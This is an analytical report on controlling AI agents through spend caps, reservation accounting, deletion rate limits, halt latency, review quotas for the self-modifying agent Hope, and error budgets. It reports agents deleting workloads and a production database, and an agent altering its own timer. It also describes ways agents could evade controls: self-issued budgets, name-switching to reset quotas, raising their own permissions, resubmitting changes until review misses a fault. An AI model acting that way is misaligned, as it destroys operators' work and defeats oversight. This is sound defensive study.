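The software developer Simon Willison wants every service that charges by use to have a hard budget cap by default, which customers could choose to remove. He points out in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026) that a warning email sent at midnight doesn't help a customer who is asleep.

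The main objection is that a cap can shut down a working business. Willison expects most companies to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. That seems right for an experiment or an internal tool. An online shop in its busiest week might lose more from an hour offline than from the extra charges, so it would need a higher cap or separate caps for its essential and experimental services.

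Cloud providers have begun to offer such caps. Google Cloud introduced monthly caps on specific services in July 2026. In September, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a limit that pauses a customer's project for the rest of the month, though it first released the feature to a small group of customers.

Before the AWS announcement, InfoQ (2026) warned that budget-based controls take effect when the provider calculates the bill, which may be long after the agent has acted. It recommended alerts triggered by the action itself, such as starting a new machine. These arrive sooner but still depend on someone responding. It also recommended giving each agent its own account, with rules that take effect before any money is spent by refusing access to large machines and to models the agent doesn't need.

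A setting called a cap may not stop spending in time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, the Australian consultant Jesse Davies had left an access key in a published project. An attacker used it to make more than 60,000 requests overnight, running up a bill of about $18,400 despite a budget of about $7 and a spending cap of $1,400. This could happen if the provider counts spending with a delay, just as Knight Capital's monitors showed its trades only after they had happened.

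Model providers also enforce limits on their own servers. OpenAI, for example, lets customers cap the length of each answer, and Anthropic lets them cap a workspace's spending. Khan considers these limits stronger than any in the customer's own software, because that software can't bypass them. But they are often too coarse. A cap on a whole workspace can't stop one sub-agent from using up the others' allowance, and one provider's cap doesn't count what the agent spends with another.

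### How reservation works

Operators who want a separate limit for each agent or task therefore need to count the spending themselves. The obvious method is to check the balance before each call and subtract the cost afterward. This fails when several sub-agents work at once. Suppose that $10 remains, and sub-agents A and B each want to make a call that will cost $8:

1. A reads the balance, sees $10 and starts its call.
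2. B reads the balance while A's call is still running. It also sees $10, because A's cost has not yet been subtracted, and starts its own call.
3. Both calls finish, and the sub-agents have spent $16 from a budget of $10.

Neither sub-agent broke the rule, since the balance covered each call when its sub-agent checked. With ten sub-agents, the same sequence could cost $80.

Reservation prevents this by subtracting the money before the call. The enforcement layer does the following:

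1. It calculates the most that A's call could cost, from the length of the prompt and the longest answer allowed. Suppose this is $8.
2. It compares that amount with the balance and, if there is enough, subtracts it immediately. The balance is now $2.
3. It refuses B's request, because $2 does not cover another $8.
4. When A's call ends, it looks up the actual cost. If that was $5, it returns $3, and the balance rises to $5.

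If a call fails, Khan's system keeps the full reservation, since the provider may still charge for it.

The check and the subtraction in the second step must happen as a single operation. Otherwise, both sub-agents could pass the check before either reservation reduced the balance. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes other sub-agents wait until the operation is complete.

If *S* is the money already spent, *R* is the money currently reserved and *B* is the budget, then at every moment

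*S* + *R* ≤ *B*.

A new reservation goes ahead only if the total stays within *B*. When a call ends, its actual cost replaces its reservation. This can't raise the total if the reservation was at least as large as the cost.

### Three sub-agents and one balance

Khan tested this with three sub-agents that each tried to make one call to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. A typical call cost 0.023 cents. In most versions of the test, the budget was 0.060 cents, enough for two calls but not three.

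He compared ordinary Python code with a system he had written in Rust, another programming language. His system treats a budget as an object that only one part of the program can own. To share a budget, the program must split it into separate budgets, which eliminates the original. Rust's compiler, which checks the code before it can run, rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it twice. He ran each version 30 times.

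| Version | Budget (cents) | Runs over budget | Calls allowed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 0.060 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 0.060 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 0.060 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 0.100 | 0 of 30 | 3 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 0.060 | 0 of 30 | 1 |

The 30 runs of each version were nearly identical because Khan had set the model to give the same answer each time. He presents the result as showing how the fault works, not how often it occurs. In a separate 160-run test of the spending cap, with more varied answers, his system never exceeded the budget or wrongly refused a call.

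All the protected versions stayed within budget, so Python itself did not cause the overruns. The Rust system's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock. Khan translated the faulty Python pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

That could help with a self-modifying agent, which might remove a lock while making its code faster. But the compiler checks only code that uses the budget system. Khan acknowledges that code outside it, or code with permission to create budgets, can bypass the limit. An agent that can edit the list of code with that permission could grant itself a new budget.

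For a single agent, the Rust system had no advantage over a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates. The counter also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. Agent Contracts, the system by Ye and Tan, did equally well in a similar comparison when it checked each call in advance.

Five other common arrangements exceeded a two-cent budget in all 30 of their runs. Three limited the number of steps or turns but not the price of each one. In a related test, overspending under such limits reached 1,395% of the cap. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they didn't block the call that exceeded the budget.

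### What reservation costs

The guarantee depends on an accurate cost estimate. If the estimate is too low, the agent can overspend, and if it is too high, the agent may have to stop with money left. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost on average. One alternative bases its estimate on earlier calls and typically reserves about twice the actual cost. Another uses the provider's token count and comes within about 10%, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

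The three-way test shows the effect of reserving too much. With the lock, the second call would have fit within the budget at its actual price, but two reservations of 0.031 cents came to 0.062 cents, just over the limit. Splitting the budget blocked every call, because each sub-agent received 0.020 cents, less than one reservation.

In a larger trial, an agent had 40 tasks and a budget of five cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents before the system refused the rest. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the same average price, but the average reservation was slightly more than a cent. When four sub-agents shared the same budget, they again stayed within it, but one made 11 calls and another only 2, because the system served requests in the order they arrived.

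Estimates can also become outdated as an agent changes. Khan doubles the estimate of a prompt's length for Anthropic's models as a safety margin. The worst undercount he found was by a factor of 1.88, for prompts with complicated tool descriptions. A self-modifying agent that writes its own tools could produce descriptions that are undercounted by more than a factor of two, so its operators would need to retest the estimates after it writes new ones.

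The estimate omits the hidden text that reasoning models produce while they work through a problem, which providers charge for. Khan reports that this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the ordinary cap on answer length doesn't limit it. His guarantee therefore excludes these models. He recommends first setting the provider's own limit on reasoning, then adding the maximum cost of that reasoning to each reservation. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, at $15 per million, this would add about 1.5 cents to each call.

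The refund in the last step also depends on an honest report of the cost. In 1,000 simulated sessions with a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 exceeded the budget, and the average overrun across all sessions was 13.9%. With a provider that reported a fifth of the cost, every session exceeded the budget, by an average of 138%. Comparing the count with the real bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. An operator could also give no refunds, which would make the reports unnecessary but leave more of the budget unused.

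### Deliberate attempts to exhaust a budget

The overruns in the catalog were accidents, but an attacker can cause one on purpose. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do so by altering what an agent receives from its tools. An attacker can plant text that stays in the agent's prompt, return an enormous result, or send repeated error messages that keep the agent retrying. The agent may still finish its task, so the operator might notice only the cost.

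Planted text is expensive because the agent usually sends its earlier tool results to the model again with each new call. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls, and before each one a tool returns 20,000 tokens of useless text. The first call includes one such result and the last includes all 30. Together, the calls process

20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 9.3 million

tokens of useless text. A limit of 30 calls would allow all of it. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple the total.

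Chen and colleagues propose a defense that does not rely on the agent to limit its own token use. Before the task begins, a trusted system divides it into a fixed set of steps. Each step gets a token budget once, when it is ready to start. All calls pass through a gateway that reserves tokens in advance. The system independently checks that a step is complete before the next one can begin. The agent can change its plan within a step, but it cannot create new steps with new budgets.

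If a step runs out of tokens or shows signs of an attack, the system may let the agent try again with tokens from a shared recovery pool. Retries never refill the pool. If the steps have budgets *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*n*</sub> and the pool holds *P*, the agent can use at most

*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>*n*</sub> + *P*

tokens. With five steps of 20,000 tokens each and a pool of 30,000, the maximum is 130,000, however many errors the attacker sends. Chen and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed a bound on total use and that the agents remained useful on ordinary tasks.

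The design suits work that an operator can divide in advance and check afterward, such as processing an order. It would be harder to apply to an agent that improves its own code, because the operator may not know which steps an improvement will require. Any hard limit also lets an attacker interrupt the agent's work by using up its tokens. The recovery pool makes this harder but can't rule it out.

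Khan does not present his system as a defense against attackers, who could write prompts that cost more than it estimates. He thinks cost caps address a different problem from safety controls and defenses against malicious input. Operators can use cost caps alongside both, but not as a replacement for either.

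## A cleanup agent that deleted 200 workloads in 90 seconds

A spend cap limits an agent's bill, but some of an agent's most damaging actions cost almost nothing. In a 2026 talk, *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Sachin Malhotra of Anthropic described an agent that set out to clean up unused workloads (jobs running on a shared computer cluster). It deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, including training runs.

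### The empty filter

The agent had listed the workloads it had classified as unneeded. One stage of its cleanup command then returned nothing, which removed the filter for those workloads, so the command matched every workload. The deletions affected about 20 engineers. Malhotra says some of the training runs may not have saved a checkpoint, so it is unclear how much work was permanently lost.

No permission check stopped the agent, because it was using Malhotra's own access token and he was allowed to delete the workloads.

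Ordinary automation has caused similar accidents. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a Google engineer who tried to send one rack of machines to have their disks erased. A faulty query selected every machine in Google's content delivery network, and the cleanup took two days. In another case, the data used by a script for retiring old network switches changed, and the script began to match all the load balancers, which handled traffic entering the datacenters. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes a third accident, in which a program assumed that any machine with an unused first disk held no data. It wiped an entire database cluster, though Google still had other copies.

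Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises programmers to watch for empty input, and a check for an empty filter would have prevented the deletions at Anthropic. That check would not have prevented the database accident, where the input was complete but the program misread it. Perot and Schulman therefore recommend a central service that approves or refuses disruptive operations, whichever program requests them. Google has run one since 2009. One of their example rules allows at most 1% of a datacenter's load balancers to be retired per hour. Another works as a circuit breaker and stops upgrades to network switches if recent upgrades have broken some. A self-modifying agent would also be unable to alter a service like this.

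### A cap on deletions

A neighboring team added a check to Kubernetes, the software that manages the cluster. The check allows a fixed number of deletions per hour for each type of resource in each namespace, a named section of the cluster. The agent needs no approval until it reaches the limit. Anthropic could have removed the agent's permission to delete anything, but then a person would have had to do every routine cleanup.

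People can override the limit in exceptional cases, but the override does not work in an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command. Google's service also allows emergency overrides, which expire automatically.

Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. Suppose a single token bucket held 20 deletion permits and gained 20 an hour. It would have gained only half a permit in 90 seconds, so 20 deletions would have gone through and the other 180 would have failed.

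Separate buckets for each namespace might have prevented far fewer deletions. The 200 workloads came to about ten per engineer, so if each engineer had a namespace with an allowance of 20 deletions, and the workloads were spread evenly, the agent could have deleted all 200 without reaching any limit. A cap per namespace limits how much any one engineer can lose, but protecting the whole group also requires a cap on the agent's total deletions.

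### Stopping the agent in time

Another approach is to let the agent work freely and halt it when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks the company's research models and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Malhotra's agent deleted about 2.2 workloads a second, so it would have deleted about 78 if a halt had taken 35 seconds to take effect. The table compares this with other delays.

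| Control | Seconds until deletions stop | Workloads deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket of 20, refilled at 20 an hour | 9 | 20 |
| Decision to halt at the first deletion | 35 | 78 |
| Automatic decision to halt at the 20th deletion | 44 | 98 |
| Person decides to halt after 30 seconds | 65 | 144 |
| Person decides to halt after 1 minute | 95 | 200 |

These figures are illustrative because they combine one company's response time with an accident at another. OpenAI's system stops a model from producing output, which might not stop a deletion script the agent had already started. Even so, a halt would have had to take effect within nine seconds to match the bucket.

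People usually take longer than 90 seconds to notice a problem, and a halt can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident in which an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if the system itself goes down.

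Someone also has to respond when an agent hits a rate limit, because the allowance refills. If the cleanup agent had kept retrying at 20 deletions an hour, it would have deleted the remaining 180 workloads in nine hours, so a fault that began in the evening could have destroyed all 200 by morning.

Malhotra therefore combines rate limits with alarms on an agent's total activity. His team, which runs Anthropic's systems for testing and merging code, has an agent that investigates failed test jobs. One morning, the agent began opening far more investigations per hour than normal, and an alarm alerted the engineer on duty. Each investigation looked reasonable by itself because a job had failed, so a limit on individual actions would have allowed them all. But dozens of the jobs had failed with the same error because of a single infrastructure fault.

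The team fixed the problem by adding an instruction to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations. Malhotra says an instruction like this works about 80% of the time. That is good enough to reduce duplicate work, but not to protect data. If each occasion were independent, the agent would follow the instruction ten times in a row only 11% of the time.

Instructions about budgets may have even less effect. Ramp Labs put a running count of remaining tokens in coding agents' prompts and warned the agents that they would fail if they exceeded their budget. In over 14,000 messages, no agent mentioned the budget, and token use and success rates barely changed. Agents that ignore their budget would at least have no reason to rush as they neared the limit, unlike some traders, who may rush before a trading halt.

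### How large the cap should be

Malhotra decides how much freedom an agent should have by asking whether it can undo the action, how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone would notice.

Malhotra illustrates visibility with a list of tests that engineers have temporarily switched off, usually because they fail unpredictably. An agent can re-enable a test or skip one, and the software receives almost identical requests for both. If the agent wrongly re-enables a test, everyone sees it fail and a person can switch it off again, but wrongly skipping one may let a real bug reach customers while all the remaining checks pass. Malhotra's team lets the agent re-enable tests but leaves skipping to the engineer on duty, and the system keeps a record.

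The token bucket formula shows why it matters how quickly people notice mistakes. If they take time *T* to notice one, the agent can take up to *b* + *rT* wrong actions first. Suppose an agent may make five changes at once (*b*) and gains five more a day (*r*). It can make at most 5 wrong changes if people notice within an hour, but 75, or 15 times as many, if the action fails quietly and they take two weeks to notice.

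Skipping tests is especially risky for a self-modifying agent, because its patches may have to pass those tests before it can adopt them. An agent allowed to skip even one test a day could skip the one its next patch would fail.

Visible mistakes also need a limit. Malhotra counts an unnecessary call to the engineer on duty as a minor error, which is fair for a single call. But a hundred calls in one night could lead staff to ignore the next one, and Knight Capital's employees overlooked 97 e-mails about the fault in their router. Malhotra recommends a rate limit on everything an agent can change, with higher limits for harmless actions. For example, an agent might be allowed more deletions in its own namespace than in a shared one.

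The same action can also need different treatment in different places. In Malhotra's example, an agent that introduces new features may switch a feature on for all internal testers, watch for bug reports and switch it off again. It can't release the feature to the public without a key held by someone else, because a mistake there would affect far more people.

### Who assigns the name

A cap on an agent's total actions works only if the system can reliably identify the agent. If the agent supplies its own name with each request, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin", then call itself "Sachin two" and start again. With an allowance of 20 deletions per name, it could have deleted all 200 workloads by using ten names.

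Malhotra's design puts a proxy between the agent and everything else. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends a request, such as an instruction to start a job, without choosing a name.
2. The proxy, which holds the real access credentials, adds the identity that the infrastructure has assigned to the agent.
3. The cluster writes that identity on the new job as a label.
4. Any further jobs that this job starts inherit the label, and all their actions count toward the same limits.

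The ban on overrides in agent sessions also depends on this design, because an agent that could present itself as a person could use the override. When an agent borrows its operator's token, as the cleanup agent did, the system may be unable to tell the agent from the operator.

The proxy can also give each session its own ID, which helps operators find the one causing trouble. But a cap should be tied to the agent's permanent identity, because a per-session count would reset with every new session or patch.

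### GitHub's limits

GitHub has built similar controls into its Agentic Workflows, which let AI agents do routine work on software projects. The agent can read the project but can't change it. It submits a list of requests, and a separate job with the necessary permissions carries out those that the limits allow. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives a default maximum for each kind of request, including these:

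| Request | Default maximum |
|---|---|
| Create an issue (a bug report or task) | 1 |
| Merge a pull request (a proposed code change) | 1 |
| Assign work to GitHub's coding agent | 1 |
| Add labels | 5 |
| Close pull requests without merging them | 10 |
| Report a missing tool | Unlimited |

The numbers partly match Malhotra's advice. People can reopen a closed pull request, while a merged one changes the project's code, and a report of a missing tool only provides information. But creating an issue is also easy to undo, and the default allows only one, possibly to save people's time. GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* advises operators to match an agent's output to the time available for review.

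GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that the limit on assigning work prevents a chain reaction. If one agent could start three others, and each of those three more, the fifth round would add 243 agents. With a limit of one, each round adds only one. The same page gives a default of one for starting other workflows, but *Safe Outputs* gives three, which could permit the growth the lower limit was meant to prevent. GitHub also imposes delays of five seconds between workflow starts and ten seconds between agent assignments, which operators can't turn off.

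By default, GitHub stops an agent after 20 minutes and runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine, which also reduces the risk of sub-agents overspending simultaneously. Operators can require a person's approval for sensitive requests and cap how often each user may start a workflow, for example at five runs an hour. The limits on requests apply to each run, so five runs could still close 50 pull requests. Unless the operator changes the setting, the cap on runs exempts everyone with permission to change the project, so an agent that could start workflows through such a person's account would have no hourly limit.

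GitHub also limits each pull request to changing 100 files by default, according to its *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. If an agent exceeds the limit, the request fails with an error message that identifies the setting for raising it. That helps a human operator, but an agent told to fix errors might change the setting, as The AI Scientist did with its timer. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* keeps enforcement in the separate job and checks the compiled configuration for tampering. Operators still have to review any change the agent proposes to its own workflow file, since an approved change could legitimately raise the limit.

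### When the first deletion matters

A cap of 20 deletions is safe only if the operator can tolerate losing any 20 workloads. If 5 of the 200 were unrecoverable training runs and the agent deleted workloads in random order, the first 20 deletions would have a 41% chance of including at least one of those runs.

A single deletion can do all the damage. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one request to the hosting company Railway also removed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab reproduces the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog. It named only one storage volume, so any deletion cap above zero would have allowed it.

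Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions. A delay makes each deletion less harmful if someone notices in time, but it doesn't reduce the number of deletions. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the trash early. A delay can't preserve a running job after it stops, so the system would have to save a checkpoint before each deletion.

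If the agent submits its deletions as a batch, the enforcement layer can count them before any begin. It could treat the cleanup as a request for 200 permits and refuse the whole batch, instead of allowing the first 20. This fails if the agent deletes workloads one at a time, because the enforcement layer can't count requests it hasn't received.

When even one mistake would do too much harm, Malhotra requires a second person to approve the action. The approval request should show exactly what the agent is about to delete. An engineer might have thought a request to "delete unused workloads" was harmless, but would probably have questioned a request to delete 200 workloads belonging to 20 people.

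## Hope: 161 days of self-modification under a spending cap

A person can approve the occasional dangerous deletion, but an agent that rewrites its own code several times a day would keep an approver constantly busy. The agent Hope relies on other AI models to review its changes, and its operators cap its spending.

Hope runs on Ouroboros, a scaffold that can rewrite its own tools, prompts and core code. Each accepted change becomes part of the scaffold that runs later tasks (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, *Ouroboros*, 2026). Sometimes the agent sets out to improve itself, and finishing one improvement can schedule the search for another. At other times, ordinary work exposes a fault, and the agent decides whether to fix it.

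Hope has run longer than any other Ouroboros agent with a public record. Since February 2026 it has communicated with people through seven channels, including voice calls, Discord and email. People can suggest changes, but Hope chooses which ones to make. When users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a check for duplicates.

### From proposal to adoption

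Hope keeps its code in Git, a system that records each set of changes as a commit. A change to the code goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes the change and stages it, which means selecting the exact edits it wants to commit.
2. Automatic checks examine the version number, the data boundaries and the size of the code.
3. The system computes a fingerprint of the staged change, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the change.
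4. Several AI models review the change against the agent's constitution, a written set of principles. If too few of them respond, the change can't pass.
5. The system computes the fingerprint again. If it no longer matches, the system abandons the commit.
6. If the fingerprints match and the reviewers have approved, the system commits the change.

Without the second fingerprint, the agent could submit a harmless edit and replace it while the reviewers were reading. The edit could also change by accident if another of the agent's tasks was still writing to the same files. Any new edit cancels the earlier review, so the agent has to start again.

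The owner can also choose a stricter setting, in which another reviewer considers how the change affects the whole codebase. If a new version crashes, the system can return to an earlier reviewed version without a new review.

### What the agent can change

The launcher, which starts and supervises the agent, is separate from the code that the agent edits. The operator sends the emergency stop command, /panic, through a private channel that also carries the budget controls. The launcher handles the command before the agent can process it, then shuts down the agent and all its running programs.

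| Part of the system | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and ordinary code | Yes, after review, unless the owner has blocked all self-edits |
| Protected governance files | Only in the most permissive mode, and after review |
| Core principles of the constitution | It can't delete or demote them |
| Launcher and emergency stop | No |
| Spending limit | Not with its ordinary tools |

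The review code is in the repository that the agent edits, and Hope has already changed code of this kind. Its reviews of its own codebase kept failing because they included more text than the model could read. Hope rewrote the code that assembles this text so that it prioritizes the files most connected to the rest of the program. The change was useful, but it also let the agent influence what its reviewer would see. The constitution requires a separate review of the plan before the agent changes the limits of review.

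The owner chooses how much the agent may edit, and that choice also needs protection from the agent. Joi Lab's *Ouroboros* (2026), the documentation for a desktop version, records an April fix to stop the agent from raising its own permission mode.

Razzhigaev's *Ouroboros* (2026) documents the first version, in which the budget-tracking code was in the same repository as the rest of the agent. This code counted some spending twice, which would have stopped the agent too early. It also left the agent's background thinking out of the main total, which could have stopped the agent too late. By default, background thinking could use 10% of the budget, so an agent with a $50 limit might have spent $55. Later releases fixed both errors.

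### The record to August 6, 2026

The table gives the main figures that Razzhigaev and colleagues report for Hope's first 161 days, with daily averages.

| Measure | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI models | $110,600 | $690 |
| Tokens processed | 79.7 billion | 495 million |
| Self-modification commits | 1,085 | 7 |
| Reviewed attempts at self-edits | 1,522 | 9 |
| Public messages handled | 222,474 | 1,380 |
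| Emails | 5,507 | 34 |

The reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent changes. This rate can't be used with the totals to calculate how many edits passed, because it covers only recent reviews and the counts of commits and attempts cover different things.

The averages may also hide busy periods. The first version of Ouroboros went through more than 30 rounds of self-modification in its first 24 hours, so a quota based on an average of seven a day would have stopped it early.

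Razzhigaev and colleagues found no recorded case of Hope resisting a shutdown. That is reassuring, but they built the system themselves, and Hope is a single deployment. They did not run a second agent without the caps, so nobody can tell which problems the caps prevented. Ouroboros scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, but self-modification was turned off, so the score is evidence of the scaffold's ability and not of the safety of Hope's edits.

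### What the spending cap bounded

The cap limited how much money Hope could spend on models. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't give its size or report whether Hope ever reached it, so the $110,600 Hope spent may be far below the cap.

A tight spending cap can still allow a lot of other harm. Hope's average cost was about $1.39 per million tokens. At that rate, an email that took 20,000 tokens to write would cost less than three cents, and $690 would pay for about 25,000 emails in a day, more than four times as many as Hope handled in all 161 days. Limiting unwanted email would require a separate cap on messages.

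Hope also had an accident like the cleanup agent's, and no spending cap would have prevented it. During one period of self-directed work, a working copy of its code that contained uncommitted changes was almost entirely deleted. A rescue mechanism started before the operator reset the system.

The cap's effect also depends on the price of a call. Suppose the operator allows *C* dollars a day, each call costs *p* dollars, and no call can do more than *h* of harm. The harm in a day is then at most

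*hC*/*p*.

The table applies this to a cap of $690 a day. The last column compares each bound with the one for the original model.

| Model | Cost per call | Calls allowed per day | Relative bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.10 | 6,900 | 1 |
| Ten times cheaper | $0.01 | 69,000 | 10 |
| Same price, twice the possible harm per call | $0.10 | 6,900 | 2 |
| Ten times cheaper, twice the possible harm per call | $0.01 | 69,000 | 20 |
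| Ten times more expensive | $1.00 | 690 | 0.1 |

Switching to a model that costs a tenth as much therefore allows ten times as many calls under the same dollar cap. If the cheaper model is also less capable, it may do less harm per call, which would offset some of the increase. But newer models are often both cheaper and more capable, so an operator who never revisits the cap may be allowing much more than they intended.

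Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent that can choose its own models can change its costs by orders of magnitude. Switching models can also make the agent more capable, less likely to refuse harmful requests or easier to trick with planted instructions, without any visible change in how people give it tasks. They therefore treat a model change as an audited configuration change. A spending cap could encourage the agent to look for a cheaper provider, since it could then do more work before reaching the limit.

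The first version of Ouroboros made a smaller switch of this kind when one release moved its background thinking from a model that cost $2.00 per million tokens to one that cost $0.40. With a total budget of $50, the 10% share for background thinking would have bought 12.5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A later release corrected the price list because the software had never fetched current prices for the new model.

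An agent can also loosen its cap by becoming more efficient. Another release stopped loading every tool description into every prompt, which cut the tokens used for descriptions by about 40%. If descriptions had taken up half of each prompt, prompts would have become 20% shorter, and the same money would have bought 25% more of them. A reviewer would have good reason to approve that change and might not think of it as raising a limit.

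The desktop version of Ouroboros can run a model on the owner's computer without provider fees. A cap on paid calls would not limit these local calls, so only the computer's speed would slow the agent down.

An operator could lower the cap in proportion to the price, from $690 to $69 a day if the price falls tenfold. This keeps the number of calls the same but gives up the chance to do more useful work. The operator could instead keep the dollar cap to control the bill and add separate caps on emails, deletions and code changes. Those caps don't loosen when the price falls, but the operator should still review them when a new model can do more with each action.

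### Counting commits, lines and files

A quota on self-modification needs a unit, and the simplest is the commit. A limit of seven commits a day would match Hope's average pace, but an agent could fit more changes into each commit. The first version of Ouroboros had a principle against this, calling for "one coherent transformation per cycle".

A cap on lines per commit makes large commits harder, but it would only slow a complete rewrite, not prevent one. If each commit could change at most 200 lines, seven commits a day could change 1,400. Hope's published code has 175,755 lines, so at that rate the agent could replace that many lines in about 126 days.

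A third option is to limit the number of files a change may touch. *Capability Evolver* describes such a limit in an early version of a tool for improving agents. One release raised the limit from 12 files to 20 for repairs and from 8 to 25 for new features. A later release stopped counting logs, stored memories and other files the agent produces as it runs. This keeps routine record-keeping from using up the limit, but it also exempts stored memories, which can affect what the agent does next.

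EvoMap's current documentation, *Evolver* (2026), describes a tool that uses Git to measure how much has changed, but writes instructions for edits that another program makes. The limits are therefore better evidence of what the developers wanted than of how well a file quota works.

None of these units measures the effect of a change. In the first version of Ouroboros, a bug of a few characters, small enough to fit within a one-line quota, disabled a time limit. The program numbered its workers from zero and used the expression "x or -1" to supply −1 when a number was missing. Python treats zero as false, so the expression also replaced worker 0's number with −1. When worker 0 ran out of time, the program failed to stop it and ran the task twice.

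Large changes can also be harmless. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a patch to a web forum that included 15,710 lines of leftover database files. The agent removed them before submitting, without altering the patch's changes to the program. Under a line quota, the original patch would have counted as a very large change.

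Size quotas are still useful for keeping changes small enough to review. Hope's own reviews failed when the material became too long for the model, and people also miss more in long changes. Restricting which files the agent may touch does more to limit the effect of a change. Ouroboros, for example, protects its governance files against edits of any length.

### Asking for a focused change

The principle of one transformation per cycle was an instruction, which an agent could interpret loosely. Another principle of the first version was that the entire codebase should fit into a single prompt. At roughly ten tokens a line, Hope's code would now be almost 1.8 million tokens, well over the one-million-token limit of the model that the desktop version uses to review itself. By August, the constitution required only that every module be justified under a "complexity budget".

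In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues tested a system called ELITE that combines an instruction with enforced checks. In each round, it does the following:

1. A model proposes seven focused improvements to a coding agent.
2. The system implements each one in a separate copy of the agent.
3. Automatic checks reject copies that don't work or that change files outside the permitted area.
4. The model combines compatible improvements from the remaining copies into one new version.
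5. The system adopts the new version if it passes stricter checks. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.

ELITE calls for focused changes but doesn't limit their size, and even a focused change can ruin an agent's performance. In one round, the researchers tested all seven copies on 60 programming tasks. The agent had solved 60% of these tasks at the start of the experiment. Six of the copies solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, but the seventh solved only 3.3%.

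The final agents averaged 76.1% across three benchmarks with the enforced checks and 52.0% without them, which was below the original agent's 62.7%. The researchers removed all the checks together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction on files contributed.

In one full run, the checks rejected 7 of 48 separate changes. One had edited a file outside the permitted area, but the other six were false alarms. The stricter checks also rejected two combined versions, one of which had exceeded a limit on calls.

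### Review alongside a quota

Controlling a self-modifying agent takes both a quota, which caps the number of changes, and review, which makes each change less likely to be harmful. If 1% of Hope's 1,085 commits had contained a serious hidden fault, about 11 faulty commits would have entered its code. A stricter quota would reduce that number in proportion, but it would also block useful changes. Better review could reduce the share of changes that are faulty.

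Hope's block rate of 63.5% shows that its reviewers don't approve everything, but it doesn't measure how good their judgment is, because Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked changes were harmful or how many harmful ones passed. ELITE's six false alarms show that a strict check can often be wrong.

Using several reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each miss a certain fault 20% of the time, and any one of them can block the change. All three will miss the fault only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they always miss it together. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent.

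The choice of provider can make this worse. In the April desktop version, an owner with access only to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models got a default panel with three votes, two from copies of the same cheaper model and one from the agent's main model, which could have written the change itself.

An agent can also get a faulty change through review by repeatedly submitting new versions of it. If the reviewers have a 5% chance of missing the fault on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the agent has an even chance of succeeding by the 14th. A cap on commits doesn't prevent this, because rejected attempts don't count toward it. If the operator limits the agent to three attempts before a person has to examine the change, the chance falls to 14%.

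## Statistical Gödel Machines: a budget for mistaken self-edits

Limiting how often an agent can resubmit a change makes a faulty change less likely to get through, but it does not limit the number of faults over the agent's lifetime. With an error budget, the operator first decides how much total error to tolerate over that lifetime, and the agent may change itself only while some of the budget remains.

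### Error budgets at Google

Google's engineers set a reliability target for each service and treat the failures it permits as a budget. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes a game service that must handle 99.9% of requests correctly. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 may fail. If more fail, the team must stop all releases except security fixes and urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. Stopping releases makes sense because changes cause about 70% of outages, by Thurgood's estimate.

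The reliability target is deliberately below 100%. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that extreme reliability raises costs and delays new features, while users rarely notice it because their phone networks fail more often than the service does. According to a 2015 article from USENIX, a computing association, developers and reliability engineers agree on the budget each quarter, which keeps office politics out of decisions about risk.

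A self-modifying agent could follow the same rule. After a bad month, it would keep working but would have to stop editing itself. However, this kind of budget stops edits only after users have encountered the errors. A complete outage would use up the game service's four-week allowance in 40 minutes, but a patch that raised the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.15% would take two weeks to push the service over its budget. An agent that adopted seven patches a day would have added almost 100 more by then.

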